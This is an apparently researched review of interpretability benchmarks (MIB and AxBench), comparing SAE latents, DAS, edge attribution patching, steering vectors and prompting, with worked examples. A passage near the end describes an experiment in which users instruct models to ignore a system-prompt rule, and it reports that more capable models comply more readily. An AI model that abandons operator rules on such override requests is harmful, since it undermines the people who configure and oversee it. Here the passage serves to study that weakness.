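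| Coordinates | Answer order, MCQA, Gemma-2 | Answer order, easy ARC, Llama-3.1 | Continent, Gemma-2 | Country, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 56 (69) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 42 (56) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 39 (56) |
| SAE latents | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 42 (56) |
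| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 27 (34) |

DAS has the highest layer average on every variable that Mueller and colleagues scored this way. This is expected because it is the only one of the five methods that uses the causal model to build its coordinates as well as to choose among them. Its lead over the neuron mask still shows that the variables tend to lie along directions that combine multiple neurons, so there are better coordinates than individual neurons.

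The SAEs did not supply such coordinates. Mueller and colleagues had SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, which gives 16 combinations of task, variable and model. Averaged across layers, neurons scored higher than SAE latents in 15 combinations and tied in the other, the carry on Gemma-2. At the best layers, latents led by one point in two combinations, a city's continent and its language on Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues mention the continent as the only exception to their finding that SAEs are no better than neurons, but a one-point lead hardly matters in either case.

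Principal components had a lower layer average than SAE latents in 11 of the 16 combinations, so the latents were not consistently the worst coordinates short of swapping everything. The 11 include all six results on RAVEL, where the gap was only one to three points, and the answer letter in MCQA, where it was about 15 points. SAE latents scored below principal components mainly on the science questions, by 8 to 17 points. Mueller and colleagues suspect that principal components did badly on MCQA because they were computed from so few examples. Neither set of coordinates generally improved on neurons in these results.

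A method can score well in its best layer without isolating a variable, because choosing the right layer can be enough to separate that variable from others. In the middle layers, the position of the correct option reaches the last token of the prompt before the model looks up the corresponding letter. Swapping the whole vector at that point therefore transfers the position without the letter. This crude edit scores 77 per cent on answer order in its best layer on Gemma-2, although its average across layers is only 44. It scores 100 per cent on the answer letter, because copying the whole vector at the last token near the end of the model copies the answer.

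The best-layer scores make SAEs look worse than the averages do. In all eight multiple-choice comparisons, SAE latents scored lower in their best layer than the whole vector did in its best layer. For the answer letter in the easy science questions on Gemma-2, the latents scored 89 per cent and the whole vector 100. A mask that selected every latent would come close to swapping the whole vector, so the shortfall must come either from how the mask was learned or from the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which the experimenters added back. Neither has much to do with whether individual latents represent sensible concepts. Mueller and colleagues describe SAEs as "high-variance", and on MCQA with Llama-3.1 the latents reached 99 per cent in their best layer for the answer letter but 65 for answer order.

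On the RAVEL data, an edit that does nothing scores about 50 per cent, as it does on the original Disentangle score, because half of the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same. The SAE's 64 for continent therefore shows real separation, but its 49 for country does not, and the 53 for neurons is barely better. Even DAS averaged only 57. Huang and colleagues had found country hard to separate from language on Llama2-7B, so the low country scores could reflect how models store countries more than they reflect any method.

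Mueller and colleagues used a different score for IOI, without SAEs. Earlier researchers had found four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in GPT-2 small that make the model less likely to repeat the subject's name. These heads carry two signals, one for which name is the subject and one for where it stands in the sentence. The causal model predicts by how much GPT-2 prefers the correct name, in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

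preference = 0.069 + 2.018 × position + 0.687 × name

Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when an edit has inverted it. The formula predicts 2.774 logits when the signals are intact and 1.400 when only the name signal is inverted. The score is the mean squared difference between this prediction and GPT-2's output after the edit, so lower is better. For the name signal, DAS scored 2.08, the neuron mask 2.35 and whole heads 2.82. The methods rank in the usual order, but an error of 2.08 means the prediction is typically off by about 1.4 logits, as much as inverting the name signal is supposed to change the output. Part of that error must come from ordinary variation between sentences, which such a simple formula can't capture. Still, these scores are weak evidence that the hypothesis describes these heads well.

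### When the hypothesis may be wrong

All the baselines did badly on the carry. Half of the test pairs are random, and the carry is the same in both sums in about half of those. In the other half of the test pairs, it always differs. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 25 per cent, and one that set the carry at random would score 50. The three masks have layer averages of 37 to 47 on the two models. DAS averages 56 on Gemma-2 and 54 on Llama-3.1, and its best layers reach 69 and 65.

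These low scores tell us little about the methods, because the models may not add in this way at all. A model could, for instance, estimate that 17 + 25 is somewhere around 40, work out separately that the sum ends in 2, and settle on 42 as the only number that fits. Nothing inside such a model would correspond to the carry. There would be no feature to find, and a perfect method would do as badly as a useless one. Mueller and colleagues raise the possibility that their models have no carry variable. They also suggest that the carry might be there in a nonlinear form, which no choice of neurons or directions could isolate. A third possibility is that they looked in the wrong place, since they tried only two token positions, the end of the prompt and the end of the second number. (In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, submissions with nonlinear featurizers did improve on the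 variable-track baselines.)

For answer order, DAS scored up to 93 per cent on Gemma-2, which shows that some linear subspace behaves much as the causal model predicts. Since the variable can be found, the SAE's 65 per cent reflects a shortcoming of the SAE or of the mask on top of it. No method has yet scored comparably well on the carry, so it can't be used to rank methods in the same way.

A high score shows only that replacing a feature changes the output as one hypothesis predicts on one set of input pairs, and another hypothesis might make the same predictions on those pairs. The causal model for multiple-choice questions doesn't try to explain how the language model determines which option is correct. It treats that step as a lookup table, so the benchmark tests only what happens to the correct option's position afterwards. As with MDAS on RAVEL, DAS may also have learned to steer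 the answer instead of finding a feature that the model already uses.

All of these tests require someone to name the variable first, so MIB does not measure whether SAEs can suggest variables that nobody had thought of. Its results do undermine the case for using SAE latents to locate a variable that researchers can already define and label, because a mask over raw neurons worked as well or better and took less compute.

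### Faithfulness and two ways of scoring a circuit

The circuit track involves finding which parts of the model matter for a task, without reference to a named variable. It treats the model as a network. The nodes are components, mainly attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them, and the edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of these edges. To test one, the experimenters keep its edges unchanged and give everything outside it the values from the counterfactual input. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still give the original answer.

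The measure is called faithfulness. Let m be the model's preference, in logits, for the original answer over the counterfactual one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the preference when every edge carries counterfactual values. Suppose GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3 logits, and prefers "John" by 3 once all the edges carry values from a sentence in which Mary does the giving. With the circuit intact and the rest replaced, it prefers "Mary" by 2.4. The faithfulness of the circuit is (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9.

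Faithfulness can exceed 1. Real models contain components that push against the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may prefer "Mary" by more than the full model does. Whether that is good depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants the parts responsible for success will be pleased, but someone who wants to explain the model's actual behaviour, mistakes included, will not. MIB has a score for each purpose. Both use circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model's edges, and plot faithfulness against size:

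- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

If faithfulness were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. If faithfulness were 0.5 at every size, CPR and CMD would both be 0.5. Overshooting therefore improves CPR but counts as an error in CMD.

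To compare circuits made of edges with circuits made of whole components, MIB measures the size of both in edges. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and each neuron in it as an equal share of those edges. If a component has 10 outgoing edges and 512 neurons, then including 64 of the neurons counts as 64/512 × 10 = 1.25 edges.

Averaging over sizes avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the sizes don't count equally. Circuits with less than 5 per cent of the edges take up only a twentieth of the horizontal axis, so they have little influence on either area, though small circuits are the ones a person might hope to understand. The CMD scores for random circuits, which lie between 0.68 and 0.75, are consistent with this. A curve that stayed at 0 until half of the edges were included, then rose in a straight line to 1, would score 0.75.

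The counterfactual input also limits what a circuit can contain. In the example about Mary and John, both sentences describe someone giving something to someone. A component that detects this and prepares the model to produce a name would activate similarly on both inputs. Replacing its activation would change little, so a method could leave it out without making the circuit less faithful. A faithful circuit therefore accounts for the difference between the two answers, but may omit much of the computation that produces them.

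### Activation patching and its cheaper approximations

The direct way to find important edges is activation patching. For each edge in turn, the experimenter replaces its value with the one from the counterfactual run, records how much m changes, and restores the original value. This requires a separate run of the model for every edge on every example, which takes too much compute for large models.

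Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all of these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which m would change if an activation moved slightly. If a is the original activation and a′ the counterfactual one, the estimate is

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · gradient of m at a

One run on each input gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes through the model no longer grows with the number of edges. When applied to edges, the method is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

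The estimate is exact only if m changes in a straight line between a and a′, and in language models it often doesn't. For example, if a single number a affects the output through m = ReLU(a − 1) and goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2. But the function is flat at a = 0, so the gradient there is 0 and attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points along the way. With five points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, the gradients are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.8. The estimate becomes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, which is a bit too high but no longer misses the effect. Mueller and colleagues also used five steps, and they tried two variants. One gradually moves the model's input from the original prompt to the counterfactual one. The other moves the activations of each layer in turn, so the computation it needs grows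 with the number of layers.

Uniform gradient sampling instead learns a mask over the edges, much as DBM does over coordinates, to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. The information flow routes method uses no counterfactuals. It keeps an edge if the output of the earlier component closely resembles the input of the later one, on the assumption that the earlier component contributed much of that input.

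### Which circuit methods beat chance, and which beat each other

The table gives CMD, so lower is better. All of the attribution methods in it use counterfactual values as replacements.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | MCQA, Llama-3.1 | Hard ARC, Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
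| Attribution patching on whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Edge attribution patching did far better than chance in every case. Selecting edges rather than whole components matters a great deal, because selecting a component includes all of its outgoing edges, whether or not they are needed. On the hard science questions, component-level circuits were barely better than random ones.

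Integrated gradients help less consistently than the Qwen-2.5 column suggests. Over the 11 combinations of task and model, EAP-IG with varied inputs beat plain EAP on CMD in four, tied in four and lost in three. Its average was slightly better, 0.068 against 0.075, but plain EAP would be ahead without the result for IOI on Qwen-2.5. On CPR, in the scores that Arad and colleagues reproduce, EAP-IG with varied inputs beat plain EAP in all 11 combinations, often by a wide margin, such as 2.08 to 0.85 for IOI on Llama-3.1. The extra computation seems to help consistently with finding the edges that help the model succeed, but only occasionally with reproducing what the full model does.

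CPR and CMD can't refer to the same circuits. For IOI on Gemma-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, and a curve with an average height of 3.20 can't stay within 0.04 of 1. Presumably each score uses its own circuits, built from the same estimates. The circuits for CPR would favour edges that raise the preference for the correct answer, while those for CMD would include strong edges of either sign.

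Information flow routes did worse than random edges in three of the 11 combinations: IOI on Gemma-2 (0.75 against 0.69), IOI on Llama-3.1 and the hard science questions on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues describe the method as significantly better than random, which is true of most of their results but not of these three. The method doesn't use counterfactual inputs to isolate what matters for the task, so it may well pick strong connections that do the same thing for the original and counterfactual inputs. It can score worse than random because CMD also penalises circuits that overshoot or favour the wrong answer.

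Exact activation patching was not reliably better than the methods that approximate it. It scored 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where plain EAP did better with 0.15. This may be partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It may also be because it tests edges one at a time. If two edges carry the same information, removing one has no effect because the other still supplies it. Both therefore look unimportant, but a circuit that leaves out both fails. Attribution methods share this weakness because they also treat edges separately. Uniform gradient sampling considers many edges together and did well on IOI, with 0.03 on both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, but on MCQA it scored 0.20 on Qwen-2.5 against 0.07 for plain EAP. It also needs too much memory for the larger models.

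Mueller and colleagues write that results like these increase their confidence in "real progress in the field", and the gap between random edges and EAP supports this. But some of the differences among the better methods may come from how closely each method resembles the test. For example, plain EAP did worse on CMD in all 11 combinations when it used average activations as replacements instead of counterfactual ones. This is expected, since the test itself uses counterfactual replacements.

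The correct edges are known for only one model, which comes from InterpBench, a set of small models that researchers trained to contain circuits of their own design. MIB uses it to measure AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. The ranking differs considerably from the one on the language models. EAP-IG with varied activations comes first with 0.81. Plain EAP with average activations is next with 0.78, and with counterfactual activations it gets 0.73. EAP-IG with varied inputs, the best method overall on the language models, gets 0.71, the same as information flow routes. Exact activation patching gets 0.28, which is below the 0.44 for random scores. A single artificial model is weak evidence, and its circuit may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. But if the same thing happened in real language models, the circuits with the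 best faithfulness scores would not necessarily be the ones with the most correct edges.

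## AxBench: detecting concepts and steering generated text

RAVEL and MIB test whether an edit changes a short answer in a predicted way. In practice, people often want something looser, such as flagging passages about a topic or making a model bring that topic into whatever it writes. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues released AxBench to test both abilities. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs, the finding in the paper's title, but other methods also did badly. Most of the methods that supplied a vector to add to the model's activations steered it poorly, and steering with a written instruction had the best average score.

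### From a concept label to a dataset

AxBench starts from short descriptions of concepts, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Wu and colleagues took them from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope's SAE latents, so each concept nominally has its own latent. They used a separate list of 500 concepts for each of four layers (10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B).

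GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, then writes the examples for each concept:

1. It decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the experimenters draw instructions of that kind from a pool.
2. It answers 72 of these instructions while working the concept into each answer. These are the positive examples.
3. It answers 72 instructions of all three kinds in the normal way. These are the negative examples, and all the concepts share them to save money.
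4. For the detection test only, it also writes hard negatives. It lists words related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes answers that use them in an unrelated sense. For the gambling concept, a hard negative might discuss the chips in a computer.

The training data therefore consists of 144 examples per concept, none of them hard negatives. A detector can learn from these to tell casino text from arbitrary text, but only the test shows whether it just looks for the word "chips". *AxBench* reports that the whole process costs less than one cent per concept.

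### One direction per concept

DiffMean, the linear probe, the SAE and ReFT-r1 (a new method that Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark) all supply directions in the residual stream. To steer with a direction w, the experimenters add a multiple of it to the activation vector h of each token:

new h = h + αw

The steering factor α sets the strength of steering. If h = (1, −2) and w = (0.8, 0.6), then α = 1 changes h slightly, to (1.8, −1.4), while α = 10 gives (9, 4), which retains little of the original.

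For detection, each method scores every token, and a pooling step combines these scores into one for the passage. The paper describes this step as taking the maximum in one place and the average in another. The difference matters because a single high-scoring token, such as "chips", can set the maximum for a whole passage but has little effect on the average.

The methods differ in where their directions come from:

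- **DiffMean** uses w = (average h over tokens in positive examples) − (average h over tokens in negative examples). The detection score is h · w.
- **The linear probe** also scores tokens by h · w, but training chooses w to make σ(h · w) close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones, where σ is the sigmoid function.
- **The SAE** uses two directions. The detection score is the latent's activity, f(h · e + b), where e is its encoder direction, b is an offset and f sets low values to zero. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction d, giving h + αd.
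- **ReFT-r1**, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, learns a single direction for both jobs.

ReFT-r1 gives token i the detection score aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w). During training, it adds w to every token in proportion to the average of the k highest scores in the passage:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + (sum of the k highest scores / k) × w

If the scores are 4, 2, 0.5 and 0 and k is 2, every token receives 3w. The loss is

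loss = −log P(answer containing the concept, given the edited activations) + λ × (sum of the other scores)

The first term rewards a direction that makes the model more likely to write the positive example. The second penalises activity outside the top k, which is 0.5 here, so that only a few tokens in a passage score highly. When ReFT-r1 is used for steering after training, a chosen α replaces the average. Of the four methods, only ReFT-r1 optimises its direction to produce the desired text.

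Wu and colleagues compared these with methods that don't rely on a single direction. LoRA, a common form of finetuning, trains small matrices that change the model's weights. LoReFT learns a richer edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens in several layers. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a steering prompt for each concept, and the experimenters put it before the user's instruction.

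### Detection: most of the gap comes from choosing the latent

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four layers. The bag-of-words classifier uses only the word counts of a passage, not Gemma's activations. In the prompting row, GPT-4o-mini rates the extent to which the passage contains the concept.

| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| DiffMean | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
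| Prompting | 0.929 |
| SAE, latent chosen from labelled data | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE, latent with the published label | 0.695 |

When the SAE latent was chosen by its published label, it put about 30 per cent of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6 per cent for DiffMean. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the latent that best separated the labelled examples, the gap shrank from 24.7 to 2.5 percentage points, so about nine tenths of the SAE's deficit came from using the wrong latent. The dictionaries usually contained a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, but it was often not the one labelled with that concept.

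This result gives SAEs only limited support, because anyone with the labelled examples needed to choose a latent can subtract two averages instead, which is simpler and did slightly better. The advantage of SAEs was supposed to be that users could skip the labelled data, and the version that does so scored 0.695.

The bag-of-words classifier uses no information from Gemma, yet it came within 0.03 of the best method and almost tied with the better SAE, which raises a doubt about the test itself. It probably did well because GPT-4o-mini uses a lot of casino vocabulary when told to work casinos into an answer. Hard negatives make this shortcut less reliable, but word counts still work well because a passage about computer chips is unlikely to also mention roulette, dealers and jackpots. The test can expose a bad detector, but it is much less able to show that a good one detects anything deeper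 than vocabulary. The differences among the top six methods are also too small to support strong conclusions.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the concept is. Suppose that, at a given cut-off, a detector catches 90 per cent of positives and wrongly flags 10 per cent of negatives. If positives and negatives are equally common, nine out of ten flags are right. With 100 negatives for each positive, only about one flag in twelve is right. Most concepts are rare in real text, so the AxBench code includes a version of the test with 100 negatives per positive.

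### Three ratings and a harmonic mean

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary user requests from a collection called AlpacaEval while the method under test tries to bring in the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how fully it incorporates the concept (c), how well it relates to the request (r), and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

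score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 1 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while their ordinary average is 1.33. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 also average 1.33, but their harmonic mean is 0.

The right steering strength depends on the concept, because a small α may leave the response unchanged and a large one may make it gibberish. For each concept, the experimenters draw ten requests and generate a response to each at every factor in a fixed set. They pick the factor with the best average score on five of the requests and report its score on the other five, so that a factor that did well on the first five by chance doesn't look better than it is. Responses are at most 128 tokens long.

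Each concept's score is thus based on only five responses, but averaging over each layer's 500 concepts largely cancels out random errors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a follow-up from the same group, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated two of their own set-ups three times each, and the best steering scores differed by at most 0.05.

The judge could still be consistently biased. GPT-4o-mini writes the training examples and the steering prompts and also rates the responses, so its interpretation of a vague label affects all three. *MetaSteer* (2026) identifies this double role as a widespread concern in steering research. It compared GPT-4o-mini with one human annotator on 50 outputs, half of them from AxBench, and found an agreement of about 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench's own check found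 that the judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was very close (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57).

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a larger check, in which the researchers rated 1,200 responses themselves on the same kind of 0 to 2 scale. Their ratings agreed reasonably well with their judge's on concepts and fluency, but less well on whether the response followed the instruction. In 176 cases, they rated the response as only weakly related to the instruction while the judge rated it as strongly related. If AxBench's judge is similarly lenient, it probably overrates methods that pull the response off topic, so this error is unlikely to explain why prompting won.

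### Steering: nearly every vector does badly

The table gives the overall steering scores, where 2 is the maximum.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
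| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE, published label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen from labelled data | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

(Prompting doesn't act on a particular layer. Its scores differ between columns for the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts.)

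The low scores mean that most of these methods' responses got a zero on at least one rating. If all three ratings are at least 1, the harmonic mean is also at least 1, so no response can score between 0 and 1. With an average of 0.165, at most 16.5 per cent of the SAE's responses avoided a zero on every rating. The other five sixths or more left out the concept, ignored the request or were incoherent. The same reasoning gives at most 24 per cent for DiffMean and 10 per cent for the probe. DiffMean beat the SAE, as the paper's title suggests, but both failed on a large majority of requests. DiffMean's lead came mostly from the earlier of the two layers in each model, and in the later layers it was only about 0.02 to 0.03.

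The linear probe, the simplest baseline for detection, nearly tied for first place on that task, but SAEs beat it at steering in all four layers. One plausible reason is that the best direction for recognising a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation vector is the concept (0 or 1) plus some varying background, and the second coordinate is the same background alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly, so a good probe would learn w = (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the difference between the average activations with and without it is (1, 0), because the background averages out. Steering with the probe's direction would also lower the second coordinate, which might affect later layers as if the background had changed. An SAE steers with its decoder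 direction, which is trained to reconstruct real activation vectors, so it may avoid some of this problem.

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as DiffMean on steering, even though both add a single vector at a single layer. Its advantage seems to come from training on the text it is supposed to produce. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained an ordinary constant vector to make the positive examples more likely, without ReFT-r1's detection scores. At layer 20, it scored 0.504 on the 2B model and 0.633 on the 9B model, almost identical to ReFT-r1's 0.509 and 0.630. The detection part may make ReFT-r1 a better detector, but it doesn't seem to help with steering. Wu and colleagues describe ReFT-r1 as competitive on both tasks, which is true for detection but generous for steering, where prompting scored 0.894 against its 0.543.

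AxBench had included a similar constant vector, the supervised steering vector, which came last with an average of 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues later trained one with the same basic objective and averaged about 0.65 over the same four layers. They tuned its settings on the steering score, whereas the original study had tuned on detection, and they also varied the steering factor during training. Since the scores of two versions of nearly the same method differ 25-fold, a low score for a trained method in the table may only mean that nobody had tuned it for steering. A lack of tuning doesn't explain DiffMean's 0.239, because DiffMean has almost nothing to tune apart from α.

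### How much the labels can explain

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels may have lowered the SAEs' scores. Each published label determines which SAE latent is tested, and the rest of the test follows the label's wording. For example, a latent might respond to court citations but carry the label "specific names and geographical locations, particularly related to legal cases or contexts", which is a real AxBench label. GPT-4o-mini would then write examples full of names and places, and DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 would learn from those examples. The SAE could only push the model towards court citations, and the judge would mark it down for the lack of place names, however good the latent was.

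AxBench takes its concepts from SAE labels, which gives SAEs an advantage because every concept is one that some latent is supposed to represent. A list from another source, such as the topics a company wants its chatbot to avoid, might include concepts that no latent represents.

For detection, the labels are the main problem, since changing the latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. For steering, the same change lowered the average slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The latents that were best at recognising a concept were no better at producing it. SAE directions may be bad for steering, or recognition may be the wrong test for choosing a latent to steer with, as it seems to be for the probe. AxBench can't distinguish between these explanations because it tried only two ways of choosing latents. Later retests, including the one by Jørgensen and Hansen, got much higher scores by choosing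 latents in other ways.

### Whether prompting is a fair rival

Prompting's lead may come largely from Gemma's training to follow instructions. Steering vectors don't get this benefit, because they put the model into states that rarely or never occurred in training.

The results fit this explanation. Prompting and LoReFT scored almost the same on the 2B model, so prompting's lead comes entirely from the 9B model, where prompting rose to about 1.07 and LoReFT only to about 0.77. In the follow-up by Wu, Yu and colleagues, prompting scored 1.486 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.547 on Gemma-3-27B, against 1.230 and 1.269 for the best steering vectors. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the follow-up allowed responses of up to 768 tokens and used a smaller set of concepts. Larger models also write better in general, which should help every method, but their improved ability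 to follow instructions should help prompting the most.

That advantage doesn't count against prompting for someone who only wants to control a model's output, and neither does the extra memory a prompt uses. In *On representation steering* (2025), a Stanford blog post, AxBench's lead author Zhengxuan Wu calculates how much memory each method adds to the model's store of earlier tokens. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5 per cent and a steering vector adds about 0.02 per cent. However, somebody has to train the vector, store it and build it into the system that runs the model. Wu advises researchers always to start with a prompting baseline.

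The comparison with prompting is less useful to someone who wants to know how a model represents concepts. A successful prompt shows that Gemma can write about casinos on request, but not where or how it represents them. For that purpose, prompting is closer to a skyline, because it shows what the model could do if an intervention acted on the right internal mechanisms. It is more informative to compare methods that intervene in the same way and differ only in the direction they use, such as DiffMean and the SAE.

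Part of the gap may also come from how all these methods apply their directions. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A constant vector changes every token's activations by the same amount, so it can't reproduce this pattern even if its direction is perfect. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained a method to imitate the pattern in every layer, it scored above prompting on the two AxBench subsets they tried. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering for a short span, sometimes just the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the control while doing less harm to the model's other abilities. AxBench's low scores are therefore stronger evidence against constant steering at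 one layer than against activation steering in general.

The kind of concept also affects how steering compares with prompting. *AxBench* tests fairly specific content, which is easy to put into words. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared targets at three levels of detail, and prompting did about equally well at all three. Activation steering varied much more between levels, but could match or beat prompting at the coarsest one. A benchmark of broad traits, such as a cheerful tone, might therefore have produced a smaller gap between the two methods.

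Users can talk a model out of following a prompt, a weakness that AxBench's steering test can't detect because nobody in it tries to undo the steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models a system prompt with a rule about what to leave out, then had the user tell the model to ignore it. With the system prompt placed before the user's message, prompting's score fell from 0.561 on Gemma-2-9B to 0.427 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.275 on Gemma-3-27B. The better a model was at following instructions, the more easily the user could get it to ignore the rule. A plain trained steering vector scored 0.728 and 0.700 on the two Gemma-3 models, since a vector isn't an instruction that the user can tell the model to ignore. Without such an attack, however, prompting was also better at keeping concepts out, scoring 1.258 against 0.940 for the same kind of vector on Gemma-3-27B.

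## Retests of AxBench with better chosen SAE latents

Defenders of SAEs blame the low steering scores in AxBench on badly labeled and badly chosen latents. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and a benchmark that tests the wrong ones will miss any that steer well. Two groups have since chosen latents differently and reported much higher scores. But neither repeated AxBench with only the choice of latents changed, so some of the improvement has other causes.

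### Latents that detect and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes two roles a latent can play. An input latent responds to a pattern in the text the model reads, and an output latent pushes the model towards writing certain tokens. Automatic labels usually describe the text that activates a latent, so they cover only the input role.

To measure both roles, Arad and colleagues use the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. Applied to a latent's decoder direction, it gives a ranking of the tokens that this direction favours, and they keep the top 20. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among these 20. They compute the output score as follows:

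1. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and steer strongly with the latent.
2. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token.
3. Calculate (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability for that token, and subtract the same quantity without steering.

If "hair" becomes the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. Rank hardly affects the score, because in a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th gets a factor of 0.996. The score is therefore roughly the probability of the highest-ranked token.

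One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it has no visible effect until the model starts repeating "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength makes the model mention hair in a coherent sentence. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and found high input scores mainly in the first half of the layers and high output scores mainly in the last third. Few latents scored high on both.

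A label can therefore accurately describe what activates a latent and still be a poor guide to steering. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of this in *From Input to Output*, using an AI agent that separately describes what activates a latent and what amplifying it promotes. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 71 per cent of the latents for which both were reliable. In the paper's example, a latent that activates on words about cats promotes "cute" and "lovely".

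The output score tests whether a latent promotes the tokens on its own logit-lens list, regardless of the target concept. A latent that reliably produces "hair" would pass even if its label were "medical terms". Filtering by this score can therefore remove latents that do nothing, without correcting wrong labels.

### How much the output-score filter adds

Arad and colleagues took AxBench's pairs of concepts and latents for Gemma-2-9B and dropped those whose latent had an output score below a threshold.

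| SAE latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They call the result a nearly threefold improvement, but that is relative to AxBench's figures. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by only 1.2 in layer 31. In layer 31, three quarters of the rise over AxBench's figure was already present in the unfiltered rerun.

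Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions, or because scores from an external judge are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used GPT-4o-mini. Another likely cause is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averages these means. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over five responses and then take the harmonic mean.

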